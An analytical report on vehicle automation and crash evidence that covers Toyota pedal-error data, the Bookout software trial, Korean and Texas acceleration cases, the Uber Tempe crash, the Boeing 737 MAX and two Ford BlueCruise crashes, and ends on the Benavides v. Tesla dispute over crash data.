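In 29 of the 39 cases that NHTSA attributed to pedal error, the data showed no braking, and in another six the driver braked only in the last second or so. In 35 cases the pressure on the accelerator stayed constant or increased. Drivers who believe their foot is on the brake would be expected to do this, since they press harder when the car does not slow down. That mistaken belief also explains why so many of them reported that the brakes had failed.

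The accelerator pedal reading comes from the sensors under suspicion, but the brake reading comes from a separate switch. If the electronics had opened the throttle, most drivers should have been pressing the brake hard, and the switch should have registered it. NHTSA also drove instrumented cars on a test track and confirmed that the event data recorders (EDRs) recorded speed, braking and accelerator position correctly.

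The circumstances also suggest pedal error. In 24 of the 39 cases the driver was parking, and 24 of the drivers were at least 65. Camry buyers may be older than average, which might explain the drivers' ages, but it is hard to see why a software fault would occur more often during parking. Pedal error can be deadly. In 2003, a driver in Santa Monica, California, made this mistake and killed 10 people over a distance of 750 feet.

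An accelerator reading alone does not show what held the pedal down, so it should be read together with the brake reading. In the floor mat case, the EDR recorded a steady, high accelerator signal, as it would if a foot were pressing the pedal. But the brake switch was on throughout, and inspectors found evidence in the car that the mat had held the pedal down after the driver released it.

NHTSA believed that floor mats, not pedal error, had caused most of the rare, long runaways at high speed. The brakes could stop a test car even at full throttle, but repeated pumping uses up the vacuum that assists the driver's foot. Without that assistance and with the throttle well open, slowing a six-cylinder Camry from 30 mph at a moderate rate took 112 pounds of force on the pedal. So the brakes may also seem to fail in a real runaway if the driver pumps them.

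The car's design may also contribute to pedal error. When Toyota changed to the electronic throttle in 2002, it moved the Camry's accelerator slightly closer to the centre line of the steering wheel, and the force needed to press it became somewhat similar to that for the brake. NHTSA had no evidence that this led to mistakes, and the spacing was normal for cars of that type. Still, if complaints rose with a new model, the new pedal is as plausible a cause as the new software.

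NHTSA chose to inspect cars whose EDRs stored data from before the crash, which the EDR in a 2005 Camry did not. The best evidence for pedal error therefore came from cars other than the 2005 Camry, the model whose software NASA had studied.

### Bookout v. Toyota

A trial in Oklahoma in October 2013 concerned a 2005 Camry. Jean Bookout, aged 76, had sped down a freeway exit ramp in the car in 2007 and crashed. She was seriously injured and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. The car was not part of the recalls, and Toyota had won both injury cases that had reached a jury since the recalls, according to Claims Journal (2013).

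Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in software built into machines, was the main software witness for people suing Toyota. He writes in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013) that their lawyers had hired him and that he had led seven engineers in reviewing Toyota's source code since January 2012.

An engine computer runs many small programs, called *tasks*, in turn, and keeps a list in memory of which ones are due. If an error corrupts that list, one task may never run again while the rest continue, which engineers call *task death*. Barr argued that in the Camry a single task, known in court as "Task X", both controlled the throttle and monitored the accelerator pedal. By his account, if that task died, the throttle could stay open even after the driver released the accelerator, and the software that should have detected the fault would have stopped too. Other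 tasks would keep supplying fuel and sparks, no fault code would be recorded, and restarting the car would clear the problem.

NASA had described a failure of this kind as a hypothetical, and Barr claimed to have found ways it could begin. In the trial slides, which the Center for Auto Safety (2013) published, he lists six types of programming defect that can corrupt memory, such as writing past the end of a storage area, and reports finding all six in the 2005 four-cylinder Camry.

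The slides also describe vehicle tests in which engineers deliberately stopped the task. The car accelerated and no safety feature intervened. If the task stopped while the driver was pressing the brake, even lightly, the acceleration continued until the driver took their foot completely off the brake, which few frightened drivers would think to do.

Barr told the court there had been no pedal error, according to a trade article reposted in Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013). The jury found against Toyota, which then settled.

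### Objections to the software theory

The vehicle tests show what the car does once the task has died, but not how often it dies in normal driving or whether it died in Bookout's car. In *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, a contributor to a mailing list on system safety wrote that Barr's scenario was a plausible cause and consistent with the crash, but that being "consistent with" something is not the same as causing it. The contributor doubted that anyone could establish more than this, given how much was unknown. For example, the car had left long skid marks well before the point of impact. The plaintiffs attributed them to the parking brake, and Toyota could not offer a more plausible explanation.

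A harsher critic reviewed the testimony on Task X in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) and argued that it did not "withstand technical scrutiny". Neither the critic nor Barr was disinterested. According to a disclosure in the article, several carmakers had hired the critic's company since the review, and Barr had been working for the plaintiffs.

The theory is also hard to distinguish from pedal error. Both explanations predict sudden acceleration that leaves no fault code or damage and cannot be reproduced, which matches the typical complaint very well. A record of the brake switch or of which tasks were running could distinguish them, but the Camry's EDR had no data from before the crash, and NASA had noted that no method existed for capturing the state of the software.

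Pedal error is a much better explanation than a software fault for the mass of complaints about Toyotas that surged in parking spaces. One fast crash in a 2005 Camry, which left skid marks but no data, could have been caused by either. The jury in that case found the plaintiffs' account more convincing, but its verdict was not a scientific finding about Toyota's software in general.

Other judges have been stricter about what experts may tell a jury. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California heard a second case about a 2005 Camry, *In re Toyota Motor Corp* (2013). It admitted much of the expert evidence but excluded testimony about a specific "full-throttle bug" because the experts could have tested it and had not. In a case against Kia, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee limited testimony that interference between neighbouring circuits had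 opened the throttle through the cruise control, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the conclusion was reliable.

### When the pedal data and the speed disagree

Later cars usually store pedal data, and the dispute is now over whether the data are accurate. The most closely contested case is in South Korea. In December 2022, a grandmother was driving an SUV made by KG Mobility (formerly SsangYong) in Gangneung when it went out of control, killing her 12-year-old grandson, Lee Dohyun. The car's event data recorder (EDR) showed the accelerator at 100% for the last five seconds. The family sued, blaming a defect in the engine computer's software.

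Their lawyers checked the pedal reading against the car's speed. Asia Business Daily's *Falsely Accused of Negligence, Unable to Live with Guilt* reported that the car was travelling at 110 km/h five seconds before the crash and hardly sped up after that, although the engine was turning at up to 5,500 revolutions per minute. The National Forensic Service's analysis of the EDR data gave a final speed of 116 km/h. In April 2024, a driver took the same model along the same road and held the accelerator down for five seconds from 110 km/h. The car reached 135 to 140 km/h, according to Asia Business Daily's *First Reenactment Test Conducted at Sudden Acceleration Suspected Accident Site*. A court-appointed expert calculated 136.5 km/h.

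That is a gain of about 26 km/h, while the EDR data imply a gain of 6 km/h, and the family argued that the pedal reading must be false. *KG Mobility refutes results of re-enactment test* reports that the company rejected this argument.

The discrepancy is real, but it supports the family's case less than it seems to. The car should gain speed just as quickly whether the engine computer or the driver opens the throttle fully, so both sides have to explain the missing 20 km/h. Damage to the engine or gearbox earlier in the incident might explain it, since video had shown the car giving off smoke. A throttle that was only partly open might also explain it, and would fit the family's case better.

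In May 2025 the court accepted the data from the car's event data recorder (EDR) as reliable and concluded that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, according to Asia Business Daily's *Need to Amend the Law*. The court had heard an expert on engine software and considered an analysis of the engine's sound. Lee's father announced an appeal, arguing that nobody could confuse the pedals for about 30 seconds, Asia Business Daily's *First On-Site Driving Reenactment and Testimony from ECU Expert in Korea* reported. The pedal data cover only the last five of those seconds, so they cannot show how the incident began. A driver could conceivably press the wrong pedal in panic after a fault had made the car accelerate.

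A crash that killed nine people in Seoul on July 1, 2024, was easier to judge. The 68-year-old driver said that the car had accelerated by itself and the brake pedal had gone hard. Jongsoon Lim notes in a presentation on pedal error that the forensic service found no mechanical defect. According to the event data recorder, the driver did not brake in about the last five seconds and repeatedly pressed and released the accelerator. A driver pumping the wrong pedal would produce that pattern in the pedal signal, but a throttle fault normally would not.

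Korean courts do not always accept the data or the manufacturer's account. In 2023 the Daejeon District Court acquitted a driver over a fatal 2020 crash because the car might have been defective (*Driver acquitted of fatal crash as court acknowledges possibility of unintended acceleration*, 2023). However, an acquittal requires only doubt about the driver's guilt and does not establish that the car was faulty.

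Investigators also need to know when the recorded seconds began. An EDR counts its data back from "time zero", the moment it registers the crash. *Case Study on the Time Zero (T0) of Event Data Recorder*, by Park, Park and colleagues, describes how Korean investigators compare that moment with dashcam or street video. If a car hits several things and investigators are wrong about which impact set time zero, they would match the pedal data to the wrong part of the drive.

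Video can help when there are no data. After a Tesla crashed near Spring, Texas, in April 2021, fire destroyed its data storage, but a home security camera had filmed the owner getting into the driver's seat. The NTSB (2021) reported that Autosteer, the steering part of Tesla's Autopilot, was not available when investigators tested a similar car on the same road. Neither the video nor the test could show what the driver did with the pedals. A camera pointed at the footwell could record that without depending on the pedal's own sensors.

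### The crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of June 19, 2026, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a junction at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house, where it killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the car had been in Full Self-Driving mode. This system, which Tesla now calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, only partly automates driving.

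The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), appeared on July 15. It says that the driver engaged FSD, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. According to court documents, the driver did not touch the brake in the last minute before the collision, and investigators found no mechanical problem.

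If the data are sound, it is very unlikely that FSD chose that speed. The driver's claim that FSD was on could still be true, because overriding it does not necessarily turn it off. Public accounts differ on whether it was on. The NTSB describes FSD as engaged and overridden. *NTSB Confirms Texas Tesla Had 100% Floored Accelerator Pedal During Fatal Crash* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the driver "manually overrode self-driving", but Transport Topics reports him as saying that the system was not engaged at all.

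The headline of Condon (2026), *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*, says that a human was steering the car, but the NTSB's preliminary report mentions only the accelerator. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reported that, according to court documents, the car was supposed to turn left but the steering wheel turned right. The angle of a steering wheel does not show whether a person or a motor turned it, though a measurement of the force on the wheel might.

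Nor can the pedal data show what the driver intended or believed. At least three explanations fit a floored accelerator:

- The driver may have been trying to hurry the car along. Investigators found searches on his phone for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough" and "Tesla FSD too timid". These show that he was dissatisfied with how the system drove, but not what he was doing that evening.
- He may have meant to brake. A driver who has left the pedals to the car for much of a trip has to find the right one again, and one who thinks the automation is making a mistake may do so in a hurry.
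- He may have been unconscious, with his foot resting on the pedal. He told police that he had changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out", according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs. But a person can faint or fall asleep without leaving anything for a test to find.

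Covering Katy reported that Tesla said the accelerator stayed fully down after the car hit the house. This is consistent with all three explanations. Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter, so the outcome of the case may depend on which explanation is accepted.

The NTSB's preliminary report on a Tesla that crashed into a Texas home did not determine a cause and described every aspect of the crash as still under investigation. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* nonetheless reported that the NTSB had found that the driver, not FSD, caused the crash.

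The victim's family has sued the driver and Tesla, claiming among other things that the car failed to detect the end of the road and stop. Proof that the driver pressed the accelerator would not settle whether the car should have braked anyway. A rule that lets a firm push on the accelerator cancel automatic emergency braking assumes that the driver intends to accelerate, but most of the drivers in NHTSA's pedal-error cases kept pressing the accelerator or pressed it harder while trying to stop.

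## Crash and accident investigations: Tempe, the Boeing 737 MAX and Ford BlueCruise

Most disputes about unexplained acceleration depend on a few seconds of pedal data. Safety agencies can sometimes get much more, including the software's internal logs and help from the engineers who wrote it. In the cases below, that access let investigators trace individual commands through a machine. When they failed, it was usually because the data they needed had not been stored.

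### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own experimental driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90, and one employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The car kept a detailed log of what its sensors detected, and a camera filmed the employee.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still more than 100 metres away. It never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and then labelled her a bicycle, apart from one more change to "unknown". The software predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane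 and that unknown objects would stay still. *Blind Spot* explains that the software also reset its tracking each time the label changed. It therefore discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was walking into the car's path, regardless of how she was labelled.

The system detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had built in this delay because of false alarms, to give the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. At 40 mph, a car covers about 18 metres in that second. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, as in Tempe, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently.

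When the system detected the danger, about 21 metres remained, and a car braking at 7 m/s² from 40 mph needs about 23 metres to stop. Braking without the delay would probably not have prevented the collision, but the car would have hit Herzberg at much less than the recorded 39 mph.

The Volvo also had its own forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which Uber switched off whenever its computer was driving. Uber said its system was not compatible with the Volvo's automatic braking, Streetsblog USA reported. Uber switched the Volvo's systems off partly because the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between braking commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own braking active. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber found a way to keep the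 Volvo's systems available while its computer was driving.

The operator had been watching a video on a mobile device, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported, and the camera showed her looking down towards it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she told investigators that she had been watching the self-driving system's interface and had not used her phones until she called 911. Her account was plausible because the car had a screen showing that interface.

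The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months earlier. It later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, but the engineers who revised it already knew what the software had to recognise. The log records every time the software changed its classification, but not why it kept doing so.

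### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the 737 MAX, a hidden subsystem acted when it should not have. Boeing had fitted larger engines further forward than on older 737s, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and it relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

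Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, with the regulator's agreement. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about the system. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury later acquitted him.

Boeing had also changed an override that pilots knew. On older 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped automatic nose-down trim. MCAS bypassed this cutoff because a pilot would probably be pulling back in the situation MCAS was designed for. Pilots could still counter MCAS with switches on the column, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

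Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its flight data recorder held about 69 hours of data from 19 flights, with about 1,800 measurements. The two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed by about 21 degrees throughout the last flight. The recorder stored automatic trim commands separately from the pilots' commands, so investigators could see that MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times and that the crew brought it back up until they could no longer do so.

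Because the recorder still held data from earlier flights, investigators also found that the same fault had occurred the day before. That crew cut the power to the trim motor, on the advice of a third pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. Their maintenance report left out much of what had happened, and the next crew took over an aircraft with the same faulty sensor.

Boeing then told airlines about MCAS. But on March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed with 157 people on board after another false sensor reading. Its recorder showed an automatic nose-down command that did not move the tail surface, and investigators concluded that the crew had cut power to the motor that moves it, as Boeing had advised. Later data showed the crew's trim inputs working again, followed by another MCAS command that did move the tail surface. Investigators could not have worked out this sequence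 without separate records of the commands and the surface's movement.

Even with such a complete record, investigators disagreed about what caused the bad sensor reading. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault, while American and French investigators thought a bird had hit the sensor. The Americans and French also wanted the final report to cover the crew's performance in more detail.

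### Two Fords in hands-free mode

Unlike Uber's car, the two Fords were ordinary vehicles that their owners had bought new. Each was a 2022 Mustang Mach-E travelling at night with BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation, in hands-free mode. On February 24, 2024, one hit a stationary Honda CR-V at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of an interstate highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, the other hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph in a Philadelphia work zone with a 45 mph speed limit. The Elantra's driver had stopped to help the driver of a disabled Toyota Prius, and both died.

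The NTSB found no braking or steering by the driver or the car to avoid the collision in either case. Its investigators had Ford's help and access to several of the cars' recording modules.

### What the drivers could not see

The Mach-E's adaptive cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, and the owner's manual did not say so. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) braked only when the combined radar and camera data gave it a high level of confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect any current system of this type to reach that level for a stationary car at night and at highway speed. A driver might still expect AEB to brake when the cruise control did not, since the manual said that AEB could detect vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum.

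At 75 mph on a dark highway, a driver could not count on the car to stop for a parked vehicle. ACC was designed not to respond to one, and AEB would probably not detect it with enough confidence to brake. The manual warned that detection of vehicles without tail lights was limited at night, but it gave no specific warning about stationary vehicles.

Safety ratings would not have revealed the problem either. When Ford built these cars, the US government's rating programme and IIHS tested AEB against a stopped car at no more than 25 mph. Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, tested at up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all three sets of tests.

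BlueCruise could also run with AEB switched off. It could stay in hands-free mode through a work zone if the lanes were wide enough and clearly marked. It slowed for a lower speed limit only if the driver had turned on Intelligent ACC, and even then the driver could set a cruising speed 20 mph above the limit. In hands-required mode, the maximum cruising speed was 113 mph.

The driver-monitoring system also had a hidden rule. A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's eyes, and the car gave an alert if the driver looked away from the road for five seconds straight. Glancing back for 0.2 seconds normally reset the timer. A driver could therefore look at a screen for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, while watching the road only 4% of the time.

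Ford was cautious about braking because it was concerned about false alarms, and it said it weighed this risk the same way as the rest of the industry.

### Philadelphia: the last two seconds

The Philadelphia car's BlueCruise module stored data five times a second for the last two seconds before impact. At 72.4 mph, or about 32 metres per second, the car covered roughly 65 metres in that time. The distances in this table are calculated from the speed at impact.

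| Time before impact | Distance to the Elantra | What the radar-camera system reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | 65 to 58 m | A moving car 71 m ahead, to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | 52 to 19 m | No vehicle |
| 0.4 s | 13 m | A stationary vehicle, confidence 0 out of 5 |
| 0.2 s | 6 m | A stationary vehicle, confidence 0 out of 5 |
| 0 s | 0 m | The same, with a collision warning now requested |

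At 0.4 seconds, the sensors put the Elantra 15 metres away rather than 13. The 2-metre difference is less than a tenth of a second of travel.

The moving car was probably a Hyundai Genesis whose driver had just swerved around the Elantra. The NTSB identified it by comparing the logged position with tyre marks and the Genesis driver's statement. The log also gives its rough speed. The Ford would have taken 7.3 seconds to close the 71-metre gap between them, so the Genesis was 9.7 metres per second slower, at about 49 mph.

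The module also saved one small, blurry picture a second. The picture from one second before impact shows the Elantra and what appears to be a person beside it, but the log contains no vehicle detection at that moment. The camera software never registered a threat, so the late detection probably came from the radar. AEB, which needed a confidence level of 5, did not brake.

By then, braking could have achieved very little. Even at 1 *g*, about the hardest braking possible on a dry road, 0.4 seconds would have taken less than 9 mph off the car's speed. The NTSB's own assumptions for emergency braking are 1 *g* and a 0.2-second delay while the brakes build up force. With these, the stopping distance from 72.4 mph is:

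32.4² / (2 × 9.8) + 0.2 × 32.4 ≈ 60 m

To stop in time, the car would have had to start braking within the first 0.2 seconds of the log. Most of the period when AEB could have prevented the crash therefore came before the recording began.

The NTSB concluded that the warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help if the car had been travelling at 45 mph. The stopping distance at that speed, only about 25 metres, supports this. But if the car had still detected the Elantra at 13 metres, it would have hit the Elantra at roughly 34 mph. The conclusion therefore depends on the sensors recognising the Elantra sooner. They had recognised cars sooner in tests at lower speeds, but the crash log cannot confirm that they would have done so here.

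The system requested a forward collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds before the crash, too late for any driver to react. The module recorded requests but not whether the car carried them out, so nobody knows whether the warning sounded.

### A driver whom the car rated attentive

The Philadelphia car's monitoring system recorded that the driver was looking at the windshield for the last five seconds before impact, and rated her attentive with high confidence. But an image it captured two seconds before impact shows her left hand holding a dark, rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel.

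To test how the system would classify a driver looking at a phone held there, NTSB investigators put a volunteer in a parked Mach-E, matched the position in the picture and asked the volunteer to look at a phone. The system classified this as looking through the windshield, whether the phone was upright or sideways. It could track the direction of the driver's gaze, but its camera could not detect an object in the driver's line of sight.

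The test shows that a driver could use a phone without getting an alert, but it doesn't show that this driver did. Investigators never got access to her phone. Her call records for the hour before the crash show only six calls of five seconds or less, the last about nine minutes before impact. Investigators concluded that phone use was likely because she did not react at all and because, 26 seconds before impact, she had received an alert for looking away.

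Alcohol could also explain why she did not react. Based on a hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash, the NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and going no faster than 64 mph.

### San Antonio: the module that recorded nothing

In San Antonio, the same kind of BlueCruise module saved no data about the crash. Ford suggested that the car might have lost electrical power before the module could store anything, but police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, so it still had some power. The NTSB could not explain why the module saved no data.

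This is the most important gap in the two investigations. The airbag module recorded that AEB was on and did not request braking, but not whether the car detected the Honda. If it did, the 65 mph rule may have kept ACC from slowing the car. The rule was in force, and one would expect it to allow this kind of crash, but no evidence shows that it contributed to this one.

The record of the driver's eyes survived. In the last five seconds, he looked at:

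- the centre screen for 1.4 seconds
- the road for 0.4 seconds
- the screen for 1.6 seconds
- the road for 0.4 seconds
- the screen for 1.0 second
- the road for 0.2 seconds

The driver watched the road for one second out of five, and the monitoring system rated him attentive. Data sent to Ford show two earlier alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after he had looked away for at least five and possibly eight seconds. Together with the last four seconds of looking away, these periods total 14 to 20 of the final 30 seconds.

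According to Ford's notes, however, the driver said he "was definitely paying attention to the road" and did not recall any alerts. He also said he might have glanced at the screen for directions to a charging station. He may have been sincere, since someone who keeps glancing up can easily feel that they are watching the road.

Investigators could not tell from the computers whether the Honda's lights were on at the time of the crash. Neither the Ford driver nor a driver who had swerved around the Honda remembered seeing lights on it. But a laboratory examination found a stretched filament in the Honda's left tail light. A bulb filament stretches in a violent impact if it is hot, so the brake light or parking light had been on.

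### What went unrecorded

| Question | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Did the sensors detect the stopped car? | No data | Yes, 0.4 s before impact |
| Did a collision warning sound? | No data | Requested, but no record of whether it sounded |
| Was Intelligent ACC on, and what speed limit did it detect? | Not recorded, by design | Not recorded, by design |
| What did the road ahead look like? | No pictures | Six low-resolution pictures |
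| When did the car in front change lanes? | Only a witness's estimate, 5 to 15 s before the crash | Unknown, because the log starts too late |
| What was BlueCruise doing earlier in the trip? | Detailed data stop 5.5 minutes before the crash | Only occasional changes of mode and alerts |

The missing speed-limit data weaken one of the NTSB's inferences. The NTSB reasoned that Intelligent ACC must have been off in Philadelphia, because it would have allowed at most 65 mph in a 45 mph zone. That assumes the camera had detected the 45 mph signs. The car's map still listed the limit as 55 mph, so if the camera missed the signs, Intelligent ACC could have been on and allowed up to 75 mph. The signs were clearly visible, so the NTSB is probably right, but a record of the speed limit the system was using would have settled the question.

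Investigators also needed Ford and one of its suppliers to retrieve and decrypt much of the data. Ford did not learn of one crash for two weeks, or of the other for a month, and US law did not require it to record what BlueCruise was doing.

### Why the drivers came first

The NTSB listed the driver's role first in its probable-cause findings for both crashes. In San Antonio, it blamed the driver's distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and traced that distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed the failure of Ford's systems to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, as contributing factors. The Honda's driver had been drinking heavily, which may explain why the car was there.

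In Philadelphia, the NTSB blamed the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone, which it also traced partly to overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise as contributing factors. It did not list AEB's failure to brake, although AEB had failed in much the same way as in San Antonio. The NTSB does not assign legal fault.

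The case against the San Antonio driver is strong. He had a clear view of the Honda for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds, and the driver ahead of him had avoided it. He had owned the car since it was new and knew how BlueCruise worked.

In Philadelphia, the evidence that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash is weaker. At the Ford's speed, the road gave the driver about five seconds of view, but the Genesis may have blocked part of it, and nobody knows for how long. The NTSB's argument is stronger for a driver keeping to 45 mph, who would have had almost eight seconds. The uncertainty does little to excuse this driver, who was drunk and speeding, but it limits what we can learn from the crash about drivers who are merely inattentive.

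Naming the driver first can also hide how predictable such lapses are. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, says she uses adaptive cruise control in a Subaru but avoids lane centring because "I will get distracted". If the head of a safety agency expects to get distracted, a carmaker should expect the same of its customers. The drivers were responsible for watching the road, but Ford was also responsible for a monitoring system that a 0.2-second glance could satisfy.

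### The recommendations and Ford's response

The NTSB (2026) sent six new recommendations to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford on April 14, 2026, and asked for replies within 90 days. Two of them concern crash reporting and recording. The other four concern design:

- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds that suit what the systems can do.
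- NHTSA should require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road and can tell a phone from the road behind it.
- Ford should improve its driver monitoring in the same way.
- Ford should make BlueCruise require AEB, and should limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit with Intelligent ACC.

These changes would probably not have helped equally in the two crashes. Requiring AEB would have made no difference to either, since it was already on, though the recommendation makes sense for other crashes. Homendy cites an IIHS finding that cars with both FCW and AEB had 50% fewer rear-end crashes, but the institute found no such benefit from partial automation.

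A stricter speed tolerance could have made a big difference in Philadelphia if BlueCruise required Intelligent ACC and the camera read the signs. It would have changed little in San Antonio, where the car was less than 5 mph over the limit.

Better monitoring is the change most relevant to the San Antonio crash. Euro NCAP's standard calls for a warning when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and the count resets only after a two-second look at the road. The driver's last three glances would not have reset it. But he had already received an alert eight seconds before the crash and looked back at the screen, so another warning might not have been enough.

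A more capable AEB might have helped most. From September 2029, a new US standard will require AEB in most new vehicles to avoid a stationary car at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, AEB must activate but need not prevent the collision. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would slow to about 39 mph before impact if its AEB began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. According to research the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

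Ford said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration" and pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*. That driver was in the Philadelphia crash, and police found no sign that the San Antonio driver was drunk. The board concluded that the crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise, CBT News reported. NHTSA had three investigations of the system open at the time.

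The NTSB also credited Ford for some of its choices. BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on approved highways, and it monitors the driver's eyes instead of relying only on detecting hands on the steering wheel. IIHS and Consumer Reports had rated it favourably against its competitors.

### The three cases compared

| | Tempe | 737 MAX | BlueCruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed record before impact | At least 5.6 s of sensor data, plus video of the operator | Whole flights, including earlier ones | 2 s in Philadelphia, none in San Antonio |
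| Could investigators separate human and automated commands? | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but not for every function |
| Main technical question left open | Why the software kept relabelling the pedestrian | Why the Ethiopian aircraft's sensor gave false readings | Whether the San Antonio car detected the Honda |

The length of the record greatly affected what investigators could learn. The Lion Air recorder showed them that another crew had survived the same fault the day before. If a Mach-E had failed to respond to a stopped car a week before its crash, and the driver had swerved in time, the car would probably have kept no detailed record of it.

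The designers also all had to decide how much evidence a subsystem should need before it acts. Uber and Ford worried about false alarms, so Uber's software waited a second and Ford's AEB required high confidence from its combined sensors, and both cars failed to brake. Boeing let MCAS act on a single sensor, and MCAS pushed down the nose of aircraft that were flying normally. Requiring sensors to agree would have helped in the 737 MAX, but it makes a car more likely to miss a hazard that only its radar has picked up. No single threshold is safe for every subsystem, because the harm done by a needless action or a missed one differs from one subsystem to another.

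All three designs also relied on a person as the last safeguard. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a false MCAS command within seconds, although it had not told them that MCAS existed. Ford's drivers knew that they had to supervise BlueCruise, but did not know that above 65 mph it would not respond to stopped cars. In Tempe, the Uber operator was not watching the road, and according to the NTSB, the operator's knowledge of the system was not the problem. Better information might have helped the pilots and perhaps some Ford drivers, but not the Uber operator.

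Regulators responded much more forcefully to the aircraft than to the cars. They grounded the 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the US regulator did not let it fly again until November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once per event and leave pilots enough control to counter it. The NTSB has no such power over carmakers, and its recommendations to Ford apply only to new vehicles.

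## Crash data held by manufacturers

Ford helped the NTSB retrieve and decrypt the data from the two BlueCruise crashes. A family that sues a carmaker needs the same kind of data, but has to get it from the company it is suing. If the company says it has no data, the family usually can't check. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case in federal court in Miami, the plaintiffs could check because a second copy of the data had survived in the car.

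### The Key Largo crash

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home from work in a Tesla Model S, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. He was using Autopilot and bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car ran through a T-intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe while Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

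The car's Autopilot computer then packed its data into a *collision snapshot* and sent it to Tesla. Tesla can use a snapshot to make an "augmented video" that shows what the car's software detected, calculated and commanded before a crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's system automatically confirmed it had received the snapshot. Moments later the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. A file marked for deletion can stay on the chip until other data overwrites it, but only a specialist can read it.

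### Five years without the snapshot

About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator, David Riso, took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service center. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the visit. One computer ran the center screen, and the other, the Autopilot computer, held the snapshot. A technician copied some files to a thumb drive but told Riso that the data was corrupted. The technician later stated that the Autopilot computer had stayed off during the visit. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data at the time. An expert for the plaintiffs testified that switching the computer on could start a software update and put the snapshot at risk.

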